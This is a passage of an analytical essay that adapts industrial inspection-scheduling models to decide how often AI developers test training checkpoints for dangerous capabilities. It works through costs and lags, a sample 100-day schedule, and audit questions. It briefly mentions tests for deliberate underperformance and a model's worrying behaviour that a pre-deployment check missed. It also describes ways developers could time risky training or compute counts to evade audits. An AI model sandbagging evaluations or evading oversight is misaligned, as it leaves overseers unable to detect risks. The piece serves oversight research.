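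Munford and Shahani proposed the simpler method of testing whenever the chance of a failure since the last test reaches a fixed level. This makes the frequency of tests proportional to the hazard rate, so the developer would test 12 times as often in the last ten days as in the first fifty. *Inspection Policies* compares this method and Keller's formula with the exact solution for equipment whose hazard rate rises steadily. If time is measured in hours, the best times for the first and fourteenth inspections are 206 and 1,026 hours. Keller's formula gives 178 and 1,033, and the fixed-chance method gives 246 and 921. Keller's formula is too early at first but very accurate later, which suits a training run because the late tests matter most.

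### Tests that miss and results that take time

Real inspections miss things. Wenbin Wang, in *Delay Time Modelling*, reports that industrial case studies did not support the assumption of perfect inspections. If each test has an independent chance q of catching a dangerous capability, the best interval becomes

T = √(2c/(hd)) × √(q/(2 − q)).

If an undetected capability causes a loss of $5 million a day, the optimal interval between evaluations is 5.2 days when tests always catch the capability, 4.2 days when they catch it 80% of the time, and 3.0 days when they catch it half the time.

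Testing more often does not help if the test misses a capability for the same reason each time. For example, a set of prompts may never bring out a certain kind of attack, however often the developer uses it. Let q now be the share of dangerous capabilities that the test can detect at all. Only those capabilities benefit from a shorter interval, so the best interval is √(2c/(qhd)), which rises to 5.8 days when q is 80% and 7.3 days when q is 50%. Before running a weak test more often, the developer should therefore find out whether its misses are random or systematic, for example by repeating the test on one checkpoint and then trying stronger elicitation on it.

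A fixed delay has a different effect. With an evaluation lag L and a reaction time R, the expected cost per day is

c/T + h × d × (T/2 + L + R).

The new terms don't contain T, so the best interval stays the same. But they limit what a shorter interval can achieve, as the table shows for a daily loss of $5 million and a combined lag and reaction time of 5 days.

| Interval | Cost of tests per day | Expected loss per day | Total per day |
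|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $10,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| 10 days | $20,000 | $150,000 | $170,000 |
| 5 days | $40,000 | $112,500 | $152,500 |
| 2.5 days | $80,000 | $93,750 | $173,750 |
| 1 day | $200,000 | $82,500 | $282,500 |

Testing every day instead of every 5 days costs an extra $160,000 a day and prevents only $30,000 of expected loss. Daily testing would cut the average exposure window by 80% if results and action were instant. The reduction falls to 27% (from 7.5 days to 5.5) if getting results and acting on them takes 5 days in total, and to 11% (from 17.5 days to 15.5) if it takes 15.

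Cutting the lag by one day saves $15,000 per day of the run, or about $1.5 million in total, without any extra tests. A developer could reasonably spend up to that amount on reserved chips or weekend reviewers.

Pausing training for each test changes the best interval much more. A 4-day pause adds about $3.4 million of idle chip time to the cost of a test, which raises the best interval to about 22 days. If the developer wants to test every few days, training has to continue while the tests run.

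### Warning signs before a failure

Many machines vibrate, overheat or leak before they break. The delay-time model uses these signs to prevent failures instead of only finding them. A. Christer introduced the idea for buildings in 1976, and *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) extended it to industrial plants. The model divides a machine's life into two stages. The first lasts until an inspection could detect a defect. The second, called the delay time, lasts from then until the machine fails. An inspection during the delay time gives the owner a chance to act before the failure.

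The delay time depends partly on who inspects. In one of Wang's examples, a car's exhaust falls off because a bracket has rusted through. A driver who never looks under the car has almost no warning, while a mechanic could have noticed the rust weeks or months earlier. Similarly, a test with strong elicitation may give much longer warning of a dangerous capability than a short set of questions.

Maintenance engineers also use a simpler version, the P–F interval, which is the time from the first detectable sign of failure (the potential failure, P) to the functional failure (F). Reliabilityweb's *rcm on condition task interval determination* explains that the time between inspections must be shorter than the P–F interval, and that half the P–F interval is usually short enough. The time left after detection must also be long enough to be useful. Wang points out that the P–F interval is constant,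 while the delay time varies from one defect to the next.

In a training run, P is when the AI model reaches the warning level, and F is when it reaches the real threshold. Missing a warning is more serious here than in the delay-time model, which assumes that everyone notices a failure immediately, because an AI model shows no outward sign when it crosses a threshold.

Suppose the hypothetical model takes 20 days to get from the warning level to the threshold. Under the half-interval rule, the developer tests every 10 days. Even with the usual 5 days of lag and reaction, the developer always acts in time.

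Now suppose that the warning time still averages 20 days but varies from one capability to another, following an exponential distribution. Many warnings are then short, and 22% last less than 5 days. The chance that the developer acts in time is

e^(−(L + R)/20) × (20/T) × (1 − e^(−T/20)).

| Interval | Warning always 20 days, delay of 5 days | Warning varies, delay of 5 days | Warning varies, delay of 2 days |
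|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 75% | 49% | 57% |
| 10 days | 100% | 61% | 71% |
| 5 days | 100% | 69% | 80% |
| 1 day | 100% | 76% | 88% |

The half-interval rule, which had looked completely safe, fails 39% of the time if warning times follow an exponential distribution. Even daily tests fail 24% of the time unless the developer also shortens the delay. This distribution may be too pessimistic for broad skills that improve gradually, but some abilities appear very quickly. A developer that has measured several warning times should plan around the shortest, not the average.

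### Where the analogy is weak

Owners of pumps and generators can estimate a hazard rate from hundreds of past failures. NASA's maintenance guide for facilities warns that no way of setting a maintenance interval is valid without data on how the equipment's reliability changes with age, which new systems usually lack. Every frontier training run is a new system in this sense. If a developer has completed three 100-day runs without a crossing, the hazard rate could plausibly be anything from zero to 0.01 per day, since a rate of 0.01 would give a 5% chance of no crossing in 300 days. At a daily loss of $5 million, the best interval would be 2.8 days if the rate were 0.01, and there would be no reason to test if it were zero. The plausible range extends above 0.01 if the next model is more capable than the last three.

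The loss is just as uncertain, and it may not build up day by day, because one theft can cause all of the damage. A daily rate can still describe the average loss. If thieves have a 1 in 2,000 chance per day of stealing a dangerous model, and the theft would cause $10 billion of harm, the expected loss is $5 million a day. But the probability and the harm are both guesses, and an average is a poor guide to an irreversible disaster. During reinforcement learning, a model might also do most of the harm within an hour of gaining the capability, and then neither a 5-day nor a 1-day interval would prevent it.

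A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm will choose an interval about three times as long as the one that would be best for everyone.

A developer can limit the probability of a disaster instead of putting a price on it. *Inspection Policies* describes choosing the longest interval that keeps the chance of a standby generator being broken during a power cut below a fixed limit. *A delay-time model with safety constraint* (Aven and Castro, 2009) adds safety limits to the delay-time model for failures that endanger people. In the hypothetical run, the chance that a thief who strikes at a random moment finds a dangerous model that the developer hasn't yet acted on is about h × (T/2 + L + R). With a 10-day interval and 5 days of delay, this is 3%. Keeping it below 2% requires a test every 3.3 days. No interval can bring it below 1%, because the delay alone contributes 1.5%.

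This method still needs a hazard rate. Perhaps the best use of the periodic rule is to run it backwards, from an interval that someone has proposed to the beliefs that would justify it. Rearranged, the formula gives

d = 2c/(h × T²).

With the same test cost and hazard rate, a 10-day interval is best if each undetected day costs about $1.3 million. A rule based on fourfold increases in compute can leave a 75-day gap, which is best if each undetected day costs only about $24,000, a figure a reviewer could doubt without knowing the true loss.

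### Schedules that need no hazard estimate

A minimax schedule minimizes the largest loss that any crossing time could cause. According to Chipoyera, in 1961 Derman studied inspections with a completely unknown failure distribution, and Keller's 1974 paper also includes a minimax solution.

In a simple version, if the model crosses the threshold just after test k, the developer pays c for each of k + 1 tests and loses d for each day until the next test. To keep the total the same whenever the crossing happens, each interval must be shorter than the one before by c/d, because the developer has paid for one more test. At a daily loss of $5 million, c/d is 0.04 days, or about an hour.

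For the hypothetical run, this gives about 70 tests. The first interval is 2.8 days and the last is about an hour. The worst-case cost is about $14 million, compared with $30 million for a test every 5.2 days. Five days of lag and reaction would add $25 million to both. But the tests cost up to $14 million, or a sixth of the training budget, compared with $3.9 million for testing every 5.2 days.

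This is a serious drawback of ignoring what the developer knows. The schedule provides as much protection against a dangerous capability on day 2 as on day 92. The hourly tests at the end are also of little use when each result takes four days.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) derives minimax schedules for inspections that miss faults, take time, or both. *Minimax inspection strategies for single unit systems* (Beichelt, 1981) covers owners with partial information about how long a system will last, which is closer to a developer's position. A developer's forecasters may not be able to give a hazard rate for every day, but they may agree that the chance of a crossing before day 50 is below 10%.

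If the developer has a fixed number of tests and cares only about the longest wait, it should space the tests evenly, because moving any two closer together widens another gap.

Randomizing the test dates can improve on this. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* treats the problem as a game between an inspector with a fixed number of inspections and an opponent who chooses when the event happens. The loss can grow faster or slower than the time the event goes undetected, and the inspector's best strategy is random. A developer could test every 10 days but pick the day of the first test at random from the first ten. The wait between a crossing and the next test would then average about 5 days, whatever the date of the crossing, though it could still be as long as 10.

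Unpredictable evaluation dates help a developer little when it tests its own model, because the schedule doesn't affect when capabilities emerge. They help an outside auditor more. If a company knows that the auditor will examine the checkpoints from days 30, 60 and 90, it can introduce risky training data on day 31 and have about a month before the next examination.

### Testing more often as capabilities grow

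*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes shortening the intervals between tests exponentially once training compute passes 10²² operations, before the new model approaches the performance of the previous frontier model. Developers had tested capabilities early in training, or at steady or even lengthening intervals. Under the proposal, tests would run automatically, and training would stop if they revealed a sudden jump in capabilities or suggested that the model would end up far ahead of earlier ones. Developers would also try new algorithms and data at a much smaller scale first.

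A starting point of 10²² operations is now too low, because the hypothetical run passes it in its first half hour. A better starting point would be a level of capability, such as the first successes on tasks close to the dangerous task.

Exponential shortening also needs a minimum interval. If the first interval is 20 days and each one is 20% shorter than the last, tests become more and more frequent as day 100 approaches, and the developer would have to run infinitely many to reach it. Keller's formula shortens the interval more gradually. If the hazard rate doubles every 20 days, the best interval halves every 40 days.

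*Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes the opposite schedule in a reinforcement learning experiment. The researchers evaluated the model every 10 steps for the first 250 steps, when its performance often changed rapidly, and every 50 steps afterwards. This saved money, but the late results could show only coarse trends. The researchers wanted to follow a learning curve, so missing a late change did no harm.

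Both schedules are based on the principle that tests should be frequent when the model might change in a way that matters. That is usually late in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may be in the first few hundred steps, even if pretraining showed no important changes near its end.

A developer that promises to test more often should also state what will trigger the change. Google DeepMind's policy doesn't, and Stelling and colleagues gave it a score of only 10% for evaluation frequency.

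### Uses of inspection models in AI

No published work appears to use these formulas to schedule checkpoint tests within a training run. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts many reliability engineering methods to AI, including failure definitions and field monitoring, but concludes that systems that change this quickly also need new measurements.

The closest application concerns an AI agent already in use. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that people had scored between March and August 2026. Their model has no sudden fault. Instead, the agent's reliability drifts up or down at random, so an old score becomes a less certain guide each week. The best interval is

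√(2c/(κq)),

where q is the variance that drift adds per week and κ converts uncertainty into money. The square root is the same as in the periodic rule, with drift in place of the hazard rate.

Zhang and Esposito calculated how long a score stays useful rather than a best interval, because they could estimate q but not the cost of an evaluation or the loss from unreliability. After about five weeks without an evaluation, the uncertainty was as large as the biggest change they had seen after a software update. This estimate is very rough, with a plausible range of 1 to 21 weeks, partly because reliability changed in a few steps rather than drifting smoothly. A developer estimating a hazard rate from a handful of training runs would have even less data.

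They also prove that an evaluation has no value in their model if its result can't change what the company does next. In practice, new scores arrived every two weeks, but the company changed the agent's behaviour only three times in five months. For a training run, this means a shorter interval is worthwhile only if the developer has decided in advance what it will do when a test score reaches the warning level.

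*When Should Users Check?* (2025) examines a similar trade-off for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Stopping for a user's approval takes time, but an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. When the agent got each step right 70% of the time or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The researchers could measure how often errors happened, which a developer testing for an unfamiliar capability cannot do.

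Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how quickly tests detect dangerous capabilities. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assume that AI systems advance one point per time step. With sensitive tests at every level, the average delay in detecting that a system has crossed the threshold is 0.5 steps. With tests a quarter as sensitive, the average delay is 1.5 steps, and the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10%. If testers also have few tests for dangers above level 6, that chance rises to 40%.

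The model can help a developer decide how to spend its money, although it doesn't optimise the interval between tests. Tasks just above the threshold give the developer more chances to catch a crossing it first missed. A developer whose tasks are all at or below the threshold may gain more from writing harder ones than from running the existing ones twice as often.

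## A complete schedule for one training run

The example schedule below is for the hypothetical 100-day run, in which the developer switches to new data and starts lowering the learning rate on day 90. The prices and delays come from the earlier calculations. The staff hours, warning levels and hazard rates are assumptions that a real developer would replace with its own figures.

Companies already divide their tests into tiers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent model improvements, and expert "deep dives" to make sure the automated tests measure the right things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report, adds leading indicators that can give early warning of a capability.

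### The tests and what they cost

| Tier | What the developer tests | When | Number | Time to result | Computing | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies | Loss and 1,000 short questions | Every 4 hours | 600 | Half an hour | $48,000 | 1,120 |
| Agent tests | Agent tasks, after light fine-tuning | Every 3 days from day 9 to day 90, then daily to day 100 | 38 | 2 days | $612,000 | 608 |
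| Agent tests on alarm | The checkpoint that set off a proxy | As needed | 3 | 2 days | $48,000 | 48 |
| Annealed copy | Preparation only: the day-71 checkpoint, annealed on the final data | Days 71 to 76 | 1 | 5 days | $420,000 | Included above |
| Full evaluations | Long tasks, expert review and a human trial | Day 40, day 76 (the annealed copy) and day 100 | 3 | 14 days | $525,000 | 1,920 |
| Full evaluation on escalation | A checkpoint that reached the warning level | As needed | 1 | 14 days | $175,000 | 640 |
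| Total | | | | | $1.83 million | 4,336 |

The 1,120 hours in the first row cover two engineers who keep all the testing software running for 14 weeks. Two other people spend a day checking the results of each agent test. At $150 an hour, staff time costs $650,000, and participants in the four human trials cost another $192,000. The whole programme costs about $2.7 million, or 3.2% of the training budget, not counting writing tasks and building sandboxes.

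The developer runs the short questions every four hours but compares the results with its forecast only once a day. If it compared each of the 600 results with the forecast, it could expect about 14 false alarms instead of two or three. The extra results help it spot a broken test quickly and see when during the day a change began.

Day 9 is an arbitrary date for the first agent test. A developer could instead start when the model reaches a certain level of general ability. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers of less capable models, defines its general capability threshold with benchmark scores set conservatively below the state of the art. A model crosses the threshold by reaching any one of them.

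The three-day interval is the best choice under the inspection formula if the hazard rate is 0.003 per day and each undetected day costs about $1.4 million. A developer that puts the daily loss at $5 million should run an agent test about every 1.6 days.

The full evaluation of the annealed copy should finish on day 90, and training must not move on to the new data until the result is in. Fourteen days may be too short for the evaluation, since OpenAI needed 25 days to get from its first warning about Astra to a firm conclusion. If this evaluation also took 25 days, the result would arrive on day 101 and the chips would sit idle for 11 days, at a cost of $9.2 million. Copying the day-60 checkpoint instead would avoid the wait, but the evidence would be 30 days old when training switched to the new data.

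The staffing estimate may also be too low. The schedule allows 640 hours for a full evaluation, but Anthropic spent many hundreds of hours of expert time on its alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which was only one part of the model's testing.

### How long a capability could go unaddressed

| Test that finds the capability | Average window | Longest window |
|---|---|---|
| Daily proxy, confirmed by an agent test | 3.5 days | 4 days |
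| Agent test every 3 days | 4.5 days | 6 days |
| Daily agent test, days 91 to 100 | 3.5 days | 4 days |
| Full evaluation only, for crossings after day 40 | 33 days | 51 days |

These figures assume that the test detects the capability the first time and that the developer takes one day to act. The last row is by far the worst. If the model gains a capability just after day 40, and only experts can bring it out, the next full evaluation that could detect it uses the checkpoint from day 71. The result arrives on day 90, and the developer acts on day 91.

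Adding full evaluations would help only a little, because each one takes two weeks. A better use of the day-40 evaluation is to find out what the agent tests miss. That evaluation ends on day 54. If it shows that the model can do something the agent tests didn't reveal, the developer can add the experts' prompts and tools to those tests for the remaining 46 days of the run.

### Three scenarios

In each scenario, the warning level is 10% success on the agent tasks and the threshold is 50%. For comparison, a developer that follows only the fourfold rule runs the same agent test on days 25 and 100. It gets the second result on day 102 and acts on day 103.

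**In a slow rise**, the success rate climbs steadily from zero on day 50 to 50% on day 70. It reaches the 10% warning level on day 54, so that day's test has about an even chance of raising the alarm. By day 57 it is 17.5%, well above the warning level. The developer gets the day 57 result on day 59, restricts access on day 60 and starts a full evaluation, which finishes on day 74.

The model reaches the threshold four days before that evaluation ends. The developer must therefore either put the extra safeguards in place by day 70 based on the agent tests alone, or stop training on day 69 and pay $4.2 million for five days of idle chips. The agent tests make this choice easier, because the results from days 57, 60, 63 and 66 lie on a line that reaches 50% on day 70.

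**A jump within a day.** Just after the developer saves the day-60 checkpoint, the success rate starts to rise, and it passes the 50% threshold half a day later. If the short questions detect the change, the developer starts an agent test on day 61, gets the result on day 63 and acts on day 64. If they don't, the developer waits for the scheduled test on day 63 and acts on day 66. Neither test gives any warning before the threshold is crossed. The developer could cut the time between the crossing and its response to half a day by restricting access as soon as the short questions raise an alarm, which is practical with only two or three false alarms per run.

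**If the gain comes during annealing**, the success rate stays at 5% until day 90, then rises to 50% by day 96. An agent test on the annealed copy could reveal this on day 78, so the developer could act on day 79, long before the main run reaches the new data. But the copy trains on only 200 billion tokens of that data, a twentieth of what the finished model will get, so it might not improve enough to reach the warning level. If it doesn't, the test on day 91 would show a success rate of 12.5%, and the developer would act on day 94. With tests every three days, the first result above the warning level would come from day 93, and the developer would act on day 96, the day the model reaches the threshold.

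*EvoLM* (2025) shows why a score from day 90 can be a poor guide to the finished model. It compared models trained on 20 and 40 billion tokens with complete learning-rate schedules to checkpoints from a 160-billion-token run, taken after the same numbers of tokens. The checkpoints scored lower on both general tasks and mathematical reasoning.

| Scenario | Threshold reached | Action under the schedule | Action under the fourfold rule |
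|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise | Day 70 | Day 60, 10 days before | Day 103, 33 days after |
| Jump within a day | Day 60.5 | Day 64 or 66, 3.5 or 5.5 days after | Day 103, 42.5 days after |
| Gain during annealing | Day 96 | Day 79 or 94, 17 or 2 days before | Day 103, 7 days after |

The developer would get no warning in any of these cases under the fourfold rule, because the model goes from well below the warning level to above the threshold between two tests. The developer would still find the capability, but only because the second trigger happens to fall on the last day of training.

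*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* criticises wide compute intervals because it considers a dangerous change within a threefold increase in compute conceivable. It bases this on in-context learning, the ability to use examples in a prompt, which emerged over about a fivefold increase. Late in a run, a much smaller increase could be enough, as with the jump on day 60, which takes less than 1% more compute.

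### After day 100

The developer needs a new schedule for reinforcement learning, with daily agent tests at first and a check before staff can use the model. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour check of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview. Only a small testing group could use the model while staff ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel, including tests for deliberate underperformance and a replay of a week of real coding requests. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation before allowing wider use in tools that let the model act on its own.

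The check did not reveal the most worrying behaviour Anthropic saw, which emerged later when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic concluded that it hadn't tested long agent tasks enough and should have rehearsed the process on an earlier snapshot. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar alignment evaluation that can block internal use. A check lasting a day or two is useful for finding blatant problems, but the developer should also keep monitoring afterwards and plan a longer evaluation.

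### Checking a schedule on an open model

A developer can try out a schedule on a run that has already finished. Open models are suitable because anyone can test their saved checkpoints:

1. Choose several abilities and write down what counts as having each one.
2. Test all the saved checkpoints to find when each ability first appeared.
3. Hide every checkpoint except those that the schedule would have tested.
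4. Record how late the remaining tests find each ability, and which ones they miss.
5. Move all the test dates slightly and repeat, so that the result doesn't depend on lucky timing.

The table is based on Pythia because the timing of some of its transitions is known. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on grammar rose from about 50%, the level of guessing, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Howe tested Pythia models and found that copying had appeared by 2.1 billion tokens. The table scales Pythia's run to 100 days and adds an invented jump at step 50,000, because Baherwani and colleagues found that some jumps come well into training.

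| Transition | Present by | Delay with daily proxies | Delay with agent tests | Delay with the fourfold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Day 0.7 | 0.3 days | 8.3 days | 24.3 days |
| Grammar | Day 1.3 | 0.7 days | 7.7 days | 23.7 days |
| Example jump | Day 35 | Almost none | 1 day | 65 days |

The agent tests detect copying and grammar late because they start on day 9. That is acceptable for such harmless skills. The third row is more relevant to a dangerous capability. The delays exclude the time needed to get a result and act on it. They also assume perfect tests, so a developer should repeat the exercise with realistic numbers of tasks. No test finds an ability that appears and disappears between two visible checkpoints.

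Olmo 3 is better for studying the end of a run. Its mid-training stage uses 100 billion tokens, or 1.7% as many as pretraining, so testing every 3% of the run could miss the whole stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used 12 checkpoints from that stage, the first after 1,000 steps and the last after 47,600. Someone could test all 12 to find when a gain first appears, then calculate how much later a single test at the end of the stage would have found it.

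No published study appears to have tried this with evaluations for dangerous capabilities, but a few have hidden checkpoints for other purposes. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) looked for labelling mistakes in video data by following a model's error on each example through training. It compared using every checkpoint with using every second, fifth or tenth, and using every checkpoint worked best. With moderately fewer checkpoints, the method still found most of the wrong labels, which affected the model's error over long stretches of training. It was worse at finding events in the wrong order, whose effects could differ from one checkpoint to the next. By analogy, evaluating fewer checkpoints may be more likely to miss a brief spike in ability than a lasting capability.

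*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) is more relevant to estimating when a change happens during training. It tracked a measure of how many independent directions a small model uses in its internal representations, which falls to a minimum before the model learns hard tasks. With fewer checkpoints, the estimated timing of the minimum shifted by a few hundred steps, but the minimum still came before the model learned the hard tasks every time. The largest model had only 151 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about frontier runs.

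The choice of checkpoints can also bias the result. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) fixed its selection rule before training the models used to confirm its findings. It dated each transition by the first time accuracy passed 95%, because some models briefly fell below that level long after learning the task. It then retrained each model from its original random seed to recreate the needed checkpoints, and stopped if the weights didn't match the first run. Retraining works for small models but would cost far too much for a frontier model.

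A developer's own previous run is the best one to study, if the developer kept the checkpoints. The run in *From Detection to Recovery* saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours in one stage and every 81.5 minutes in another, which is often enough to date a jump to within a few hours.

### Questions for judging a published schedule

| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the longest stretch of training between two tests? | A maximum in days and tokens that also applies late in the run | "Throughout training" or "from time to time" |
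| How long do a result and a response take? | Measured times for each kind of test, including the slowest case | Only the time the software takes to run |
| Which checkpoint did the developer test? | The step, date and training stage, with a comparison to the released model | "An early snapshot" |
| Do the test conditions stay the same? | The same prompts, tools and token limits, with new tests of old checkpoints after any change | One trend line drawn through scores from different tests |
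| What happens when the data or learning rate changes? | A test just before, another within a day or so, and an annealed copy | The same spacing as before |
| What leads to an extra test? | Numerical levels written down before the run, in addition to regular tests | A "meaningful" gain that someone has to notice first |
| How small a change can the tests detect? | A figure, with the number of tasks and the false-alarm rate | Scores without error bars |
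| What happens at the warning level? | A specific precaution, a deadline and a named person who decides | A promise to review the result |
| Has the developer tried the schedule on an earlier run? | The delay for each known transition, including any the tests missed | An argument that capabilities improve smoothly |

Published documents contain several of the weaker answers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions safety evaluations throughout training but gives no interval. OpenAI's o1 shows why the exact checkpoint matters. According to a comment quoted in thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, OpenAI ran its tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the released model. Low scores from that checkpoint could therefore understate what the released model could do.

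*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) supports the question about test conditions by recommending comparable procedures for successive checkpoints in reinforcement learning. Otherwise, a developer may keep a checkpoint with overstated gains or unnoticed faults. On extra tests, Stelling and colleagues warn that a jump may already be too large for the developer's prepared safeguards by the time the developer notices it.

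### Signs that a developer fitted the schedule to avoid a trigger

A run that ends just short of a compute trigger deserves a closer look. If the last tested model used 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, the hypothetical run ends at 3.84 times that amount, so the fourfold rule never requires a test. This could happen once by chance, but it is more suspicious if several runs in a row end at 3.8 or 3.9 times the previous figure.

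A developer can also move a trigger by changing how it counts compute. If it first estimates that its new recipe is twice as efficient as the old one, then decides during training that it is no more efficient, the triggers move from days 12.5 and 50 to days 25 and 100. If it calls the last ten days a separate run and counts from the day-90 model, compute grows by only 11% and no trigger applies. A reviewer should ask for the efficiency estimate and the definition of the run that the developer recorded before training began.

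The choice of tests can have the same effect. Warning signs include running the final test just before switching to new data, raising the warning level soon after a score came close to it, and moving to harder tasks without retesting earlier checkpoints. Another is reporting only some of the tested checkpoints, since a developer could leave out the highest scores.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation, such as a set of tasks having become too easy. The developer can make its case more convincing by giving an auditor the schedule before the run, along with the thresholds and the rules for changing them, and recording the date and reason for every change.

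A reviewer can also move the proposed test dates by a day or two and recalculate the longest exposure window. With a test every three days, this makes almost no difference. Under a fourfold rule, a trigger on day 24 leads to another on day 96, but a trigger on day 26 leads to one on day 104, after training has finished. If a small shift removes the last test, the developer should add a fixed test at the end of the run and a maximum interval before it.
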